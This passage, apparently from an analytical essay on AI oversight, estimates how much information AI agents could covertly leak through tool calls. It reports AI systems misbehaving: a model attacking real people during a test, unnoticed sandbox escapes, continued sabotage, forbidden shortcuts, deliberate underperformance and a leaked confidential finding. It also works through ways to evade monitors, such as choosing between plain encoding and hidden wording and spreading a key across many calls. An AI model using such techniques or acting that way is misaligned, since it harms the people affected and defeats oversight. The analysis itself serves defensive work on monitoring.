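Rewording can also test for hidden information. If an agent's partner does worse when it receives paraphrased messages, the exact wording may have mattered. Roger and Greenblatt cite a 2023 experiment in which rephrasing models' reasoning did not affect their answers to math and logic problems. They concluded that those models were unlikely to be hiding reasoning in their choice of words.

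### Nine real alarms in ten thousand

Suppose an operator's agents make a million tool calls, ten of which contain a hidden message. A detector that catches 90% of hidden messages and wrongly flags 1% of normal calls will find nine of the ten. It will also flag about 10,000 normal calls, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes more than 800 hours.

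In general, if a share *p* of calls contains a hidden message, the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When hidden messages are rare, a detector's false-alarm rate matters far more than its sensitivity. If ten calls in a million hide messages, raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% finds one more message. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, the stricter limit in Ghanem's proposed experiment, removes about 9,000 false alarms, but about 1,000 remain alongside the nine real detections at 90% sensitivity. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about nine of the million calls.

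The same detector would be much more useful during an outbreak like the one at OpenAI. If 10,000 of the million calls contained messages, it would correctly flag about 9,000 of them and falsely flag about 9,900 other calls. A person who checked ten flagged calls at random would almost certainly find at least one message.

False alarms are easier to manage when testing whole models than when testing individual tool calls, because there are fewer models. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a company that screens 100 downloaded models has to investigate about five clean ones, while screening a million calls would produce 50,000 false alarms.

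An operator can get some of this advantage by grouping calls by agent. Suppose the million calls come from 5,000 agents that make 200 calls each, and one agent sends all ten hidden messages. A normal agent sets off about two alarms, and the sender about eleven. If the operator investigates only agents with ten or more alarms, it has about an 80% chance of catching the sender and will probably not investigate any other agent. These figures assume that false alarms occur at random. But an agent that works with chemical names or long product codes might set off dozens of false alarms, and ten agents that hid one message each would be unlikely to reach ten alarms.

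## From measured capability to an estimate of leakage

An agent that hides ten messages among 200 calls may escape notice, but at the rate GPT-5.6 Sol reached in the incident game of Dineen and colleagues, those messages would carry only about 19 bits in total. That is enough to pick a city from a shared list but not enough for a decent password. An estimate of leakage therefore needs the number of bits received per call, the number of calls, and the chance that a monitor flags each call.

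### A 256-bit key in 136 calls

In that game, the receiver picked out one of four equally likely connections 98.8% of the time. Without errors, each message would carry 2 bits. If the receiver is right with probability *a* and its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, the amount that gets through is

bits per message = 2 + *a* log₂(*a*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/3)

which comes to 1.89 when *a* is 0.988. Any less even pattern of mistakes would let slightly more through.

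Suppose the payload is a 256-bit encryption key. Sending it two bits at a time takes 128 calls, but the whole key arrives without a mistake only about 20% of the time. At 1.89 bits per call, the theoretical minimum for reliable delivery is 136 calls. A standard error-correcting code would need somewhat more. With 160 calls, for example, the key could arrive intact about 96% of the time.

If the monitor has an independent chance *f* of flagging each call, all *N* calls go unflagged with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. For a 1% chance and 136 calls, that is about 25%. By the 69th call, the monitor is more likely than not to have raised a flag, but about 130 bits have already leaked. A thief could still use half a customer list, whereas half an encryption key is useless because guessing the other half is far beyond any computer.

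The 1% blocking rate is an assumption. In the game, the monitor approved all 320 final updates from Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. That would happen less than 5% of the time if its true blocking rate were above about 0.9%. But it also approved some updates that it should have blocked, so a more careful monitor would block more. The chance that all 136 calls pass falls to about one in a thousand if the blocking rate is 5% per call, and rises to 87% if it is 0.1%.

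The table applies the same calculation to other payloads, with a 1% chance that each call is flagged. The last column assumes that the sender uses plain encoding in 250-character strings, at six bits per character.

| Payload | Bits | Hidden calls | Chance that all pass | Calls with plain encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 listed cities | 10 | 6 | 94% | 1 |
| 20-character access key | 160 | 85 | 43% | 1 |
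| Encryption key | 256 | 136 | 25% | 1 |
| Page of 2,000 characters | 16,000 | about 8,500 | practically zero | 11 |
| Terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | 4.2 trillion | practically zero | 5.3 billion |

In Base64, the encryption key fits into one string of 43 characters. A monitor that looks for such strings will probably notice it, but the sender has to get past the monitor only once. Plain encoding is a better choice than hidden wording unless the monitor flags the string at least three-quarters of the time. A sender has little reason to use hidden wording until someone blocks plain encoding, which hardly anyone had done in the 2026 incidents.

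Covertly leaking a model's weights would take 4.2 trillion calls, or about 134 years at a thousand calls a second. Plain encoding would cut that to two months, but an operator can detect a constant thousand calls a second without reading any of them. The model would also need access to the file that holds its weights, which a search tool doesn't provide.

### Where the numbers are weakest

The rate of 1.89 bits comes from prose between partners who had practised, and nobody has measured a rate for search queries or parameters. Practice also gives the monitor more chances to detect the pair. If the monitor has the same 1% chance of flagging each of the 60 practice messages as it has for each of the other 136, all 196 pass only 14% of the time.

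The rate also depends heavily on the sender. With Claude Opus 5 as the sender, the receiver was right 36.9% of the time. By the same formula, that is 0.05 bits per message, so sending the key would take more than 5,000 calls. But Opus clearly passed information in three of its ten games and not in the other seven, so the average describes neither group, and the 5,000-call estimate is far too high for those three games.

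Paraphrasing lowers the rate, but not to zero. The three pairs that learned to communicate through a paraphraser ended with 75% to 87.5% accuracy, or roughly 0.8 to 1.3 bits per message. Sending the key would then take 204 to 324 calls, and the chance that all of them pass would fall to 13% for 204 calls and 4% for 324.

The game also simplified the sender's task, because the software gave it one finding to pass on each round. A model leaking a key would have to split the key up, keep track of which piece it sent last, and do its assigned work at the same time. It would also need the same receiver to see every call.

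Someone with a record of the messages could eventually read more of them than the receiver's score suggests. In the version of the game with four ready-made sentences, Dineen and colleagues worked out the code from the pairs' final messages and used it to decode messages from round four more accurately than the receivers had at the time. The early messages therefore already contained information that nobody could yet read.

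Treating the calls as independent may be the worst assumption. Suppose the monitor flags one code in a hundred on every call and never flags the other 99. The average chance of a flag is still 1%, but now 99% of senders get the whole key out instead of 25%. A monitor that compares messages with each other lowers that share. In the first Sol game, every final update for one finding contained the words "the investigation team remains assigned", and every update for another had "the assigned team continues investigating". Either phrase is harmless in a single message, but a monitor that kept records could detect that the sender was alternating between fixed forms.

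### Scores that understate what a model can do

A low score on a test of hidden messages can mean that a defence worked or just that the model was bad at the task. *StegoMemory* warns against reading its low success rates as robustness, since many of the failures came from the models' limited ability. A more capable model could leak more through the same software.

A model may also underperform on purpose. Anwar and colleagues note that a receiver that knows how the audit works could do badly in it, which would shrink the steganographic gap and make a hidden message look harmless. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that deliberate underperformance is impossible to detect from behaviour if the capable model matches a weaker one on every distinction the evaluator makes.

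Training can reveal capabilities that a model is hiding. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough, though it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. That side effect hardly matters for an estimate of leakage, because the operator wants the higher score regardless of why the original was lower.

Monitoring research has a similar problem measuring models' control over their written reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) identifies limitations in current tests of that control and cautions that low scores can lead to unwarranted confidence in safety.

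### When a model suspects a test

Propensity is harder still to measure, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests for its December 2026 report on monitoring, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In its own tests, OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning once it told them that a monitor was watching.

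A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says almost nothing about in which direction awareness changed those choices, or by how much.

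It isn't obvious whether models misbehave more or less when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examined this in one test environment by adding a line telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed (57% to 53%). The result is tentative and comes from a couple of days' work.

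By contrast, an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found that six models all did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for raised its results a lot if the stated purpose was right and lowered them a lot if it was wrong.

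A model's ability to recognise a test affects some tests of hidden messages more than others. *NEST* openly tells a model to hide a message, so recognising the test matters mainly if the model then refuses or underperforms. A test of whether a model would hide something unasked has to look like ordinary work. If the model guesses that researchers are checking for secret messages, it may score zero for that reason alone.

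These doubts weaken evidence of bad behaviour less than evidence of good behaviour. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later replicated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

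A clean record deserves less trust if the model suspected it was being tested. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that models get better at detecting tests with each generation, which makes it harder to measure how often they break rules outside the laboratory.

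### Whether limits should wait for a motive

Some argue that limits on output matter little as long as models show no inclination to escape. Leaking a key through wording takes more than a hundred choices that all serve that purpose, which a model wouldn't make by accident. The agents in the 2026 incidents were mostly trying to finish their tasks, and they didn't hide what they wrote. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that current AIs still seem relatively bad at concealing what they do, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs.

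Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and the search found the four break-ins the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. Neither search was designed to find messages hidden in innocent-looking queries, so the results are better evidence about break-ins than about hidden messages.

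Limits on queries also make tools less useful for every user. A model trying to escape would have other routes, such as persuading someone to help or slipping a flaw into code that people later run. A cap on hidden bits in queries would not block those routes, but training the model not to try to escape would address all of them.

The opposing view is that limits should follow capability, because nobody can verify a motive well enough to rely on it. Developers look for motives in tests, which models increasingly recognise, and in written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues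 (2026) found that some of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

A model can also leak information without having escape as a goal. Sol's sender passed on a confidential finding when the only incentive was a team score. An outsider can also supply the goal through prompt injection. The dictated leaks that Liang and colleagues tried on newer models succeeded only 0.38% of the time, but at that rate an attacker who makes a thousand attempts can expect about four successes.

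Motives also change from one version to the next. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to behave that way. An operator who based limits on a model's apparent motives would have to reassess them at every release. Rein recommends treating everything a potentially hostile model writes as untrusted input, and treating the systems that record it as critical to security.

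In one experiment in AISI's report, researchers asked a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read its actions but not its reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that the model refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If both percentages apply to the same runs, it got out unnoticed in about 16% of them. Refusals kept that number down, so motive clearly matters. But if an attacker finds a prompt that the model doesn't refuse, the relevant figure is 45%.

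Developers' own safety arguments tend to use both kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and, separately, that severe misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. It acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger, and awareness of tests more common, than the company believes. OpenAI has begun to examine the relevant propensity directly, in a section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on unintended communication between agents.

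The first position is most convincing when "escape" means copying the model itself. A hidden channel is far too slow for that, and a limit on total traffic would block the faster route while barely affecting ordinary users. The position is much weaker for a password or a customer's home city, because the payload is small and a task or a planted instruction is enough to prompt a leak. For such data, it makes sense to impose the least disruptive limits whatever goals the model appears to have, starting with restrictions on invented addresses. Rewriting every query is disruptive enough that it should depend on how sensitive the data is, and it probably isn't justified when someone is using an assistant to find a restaurant.

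### What an oracle's cap would have to count

An oracle's cap on output avoids the dispute over motive, but only if it counts the tool calls as well as the answer:

total bits ≤ bits in the answer + number of calls × most bits per call

The oracle that gives a one-bit reply about CHS-114 first makes ten searches. At Sol's rate, those searches add about 19 bits to the reply, so the system can send any of about a million messages instead of the two its designers intended.

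A cap has to hold whatever the model can do, so the operator must count all the arguments the software would accept, even those the model seems unlikely to use. If the software accepts any 250 characters from a 64-character alphabet, ten searches could carry up to 15,000 bits. Sol's rate can't serve as a cap because it comes from one experiment with one pair of models, and a better model or a better test could produce a higher rate.

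To keep the total under 20 bits, the operator would have to give the oracle a short menu for each search. With three options each time and at most ten searches, there are 88,573 possible sequences, including those in which the oracle stops early. That is 16.4 bits, or 17.4 with the answer. A fourth option would raise the total to 21.4 bits. Someone other than the oracle has to write the menu, or the oracle could hide a message in the options. The total is for one question, so if the same receiver sees the traffic from a hundred questions, the limit is a hundred times higher.

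The operator could instead let the oracle search a copy of the web stored inside the system. The oracle could then word its queries in any way, because no outsider would receive them, and the operator would have to count only the answer and the time it takes to arrive. But the oracle would miss anything announced about CHS-114 after the copy was made.
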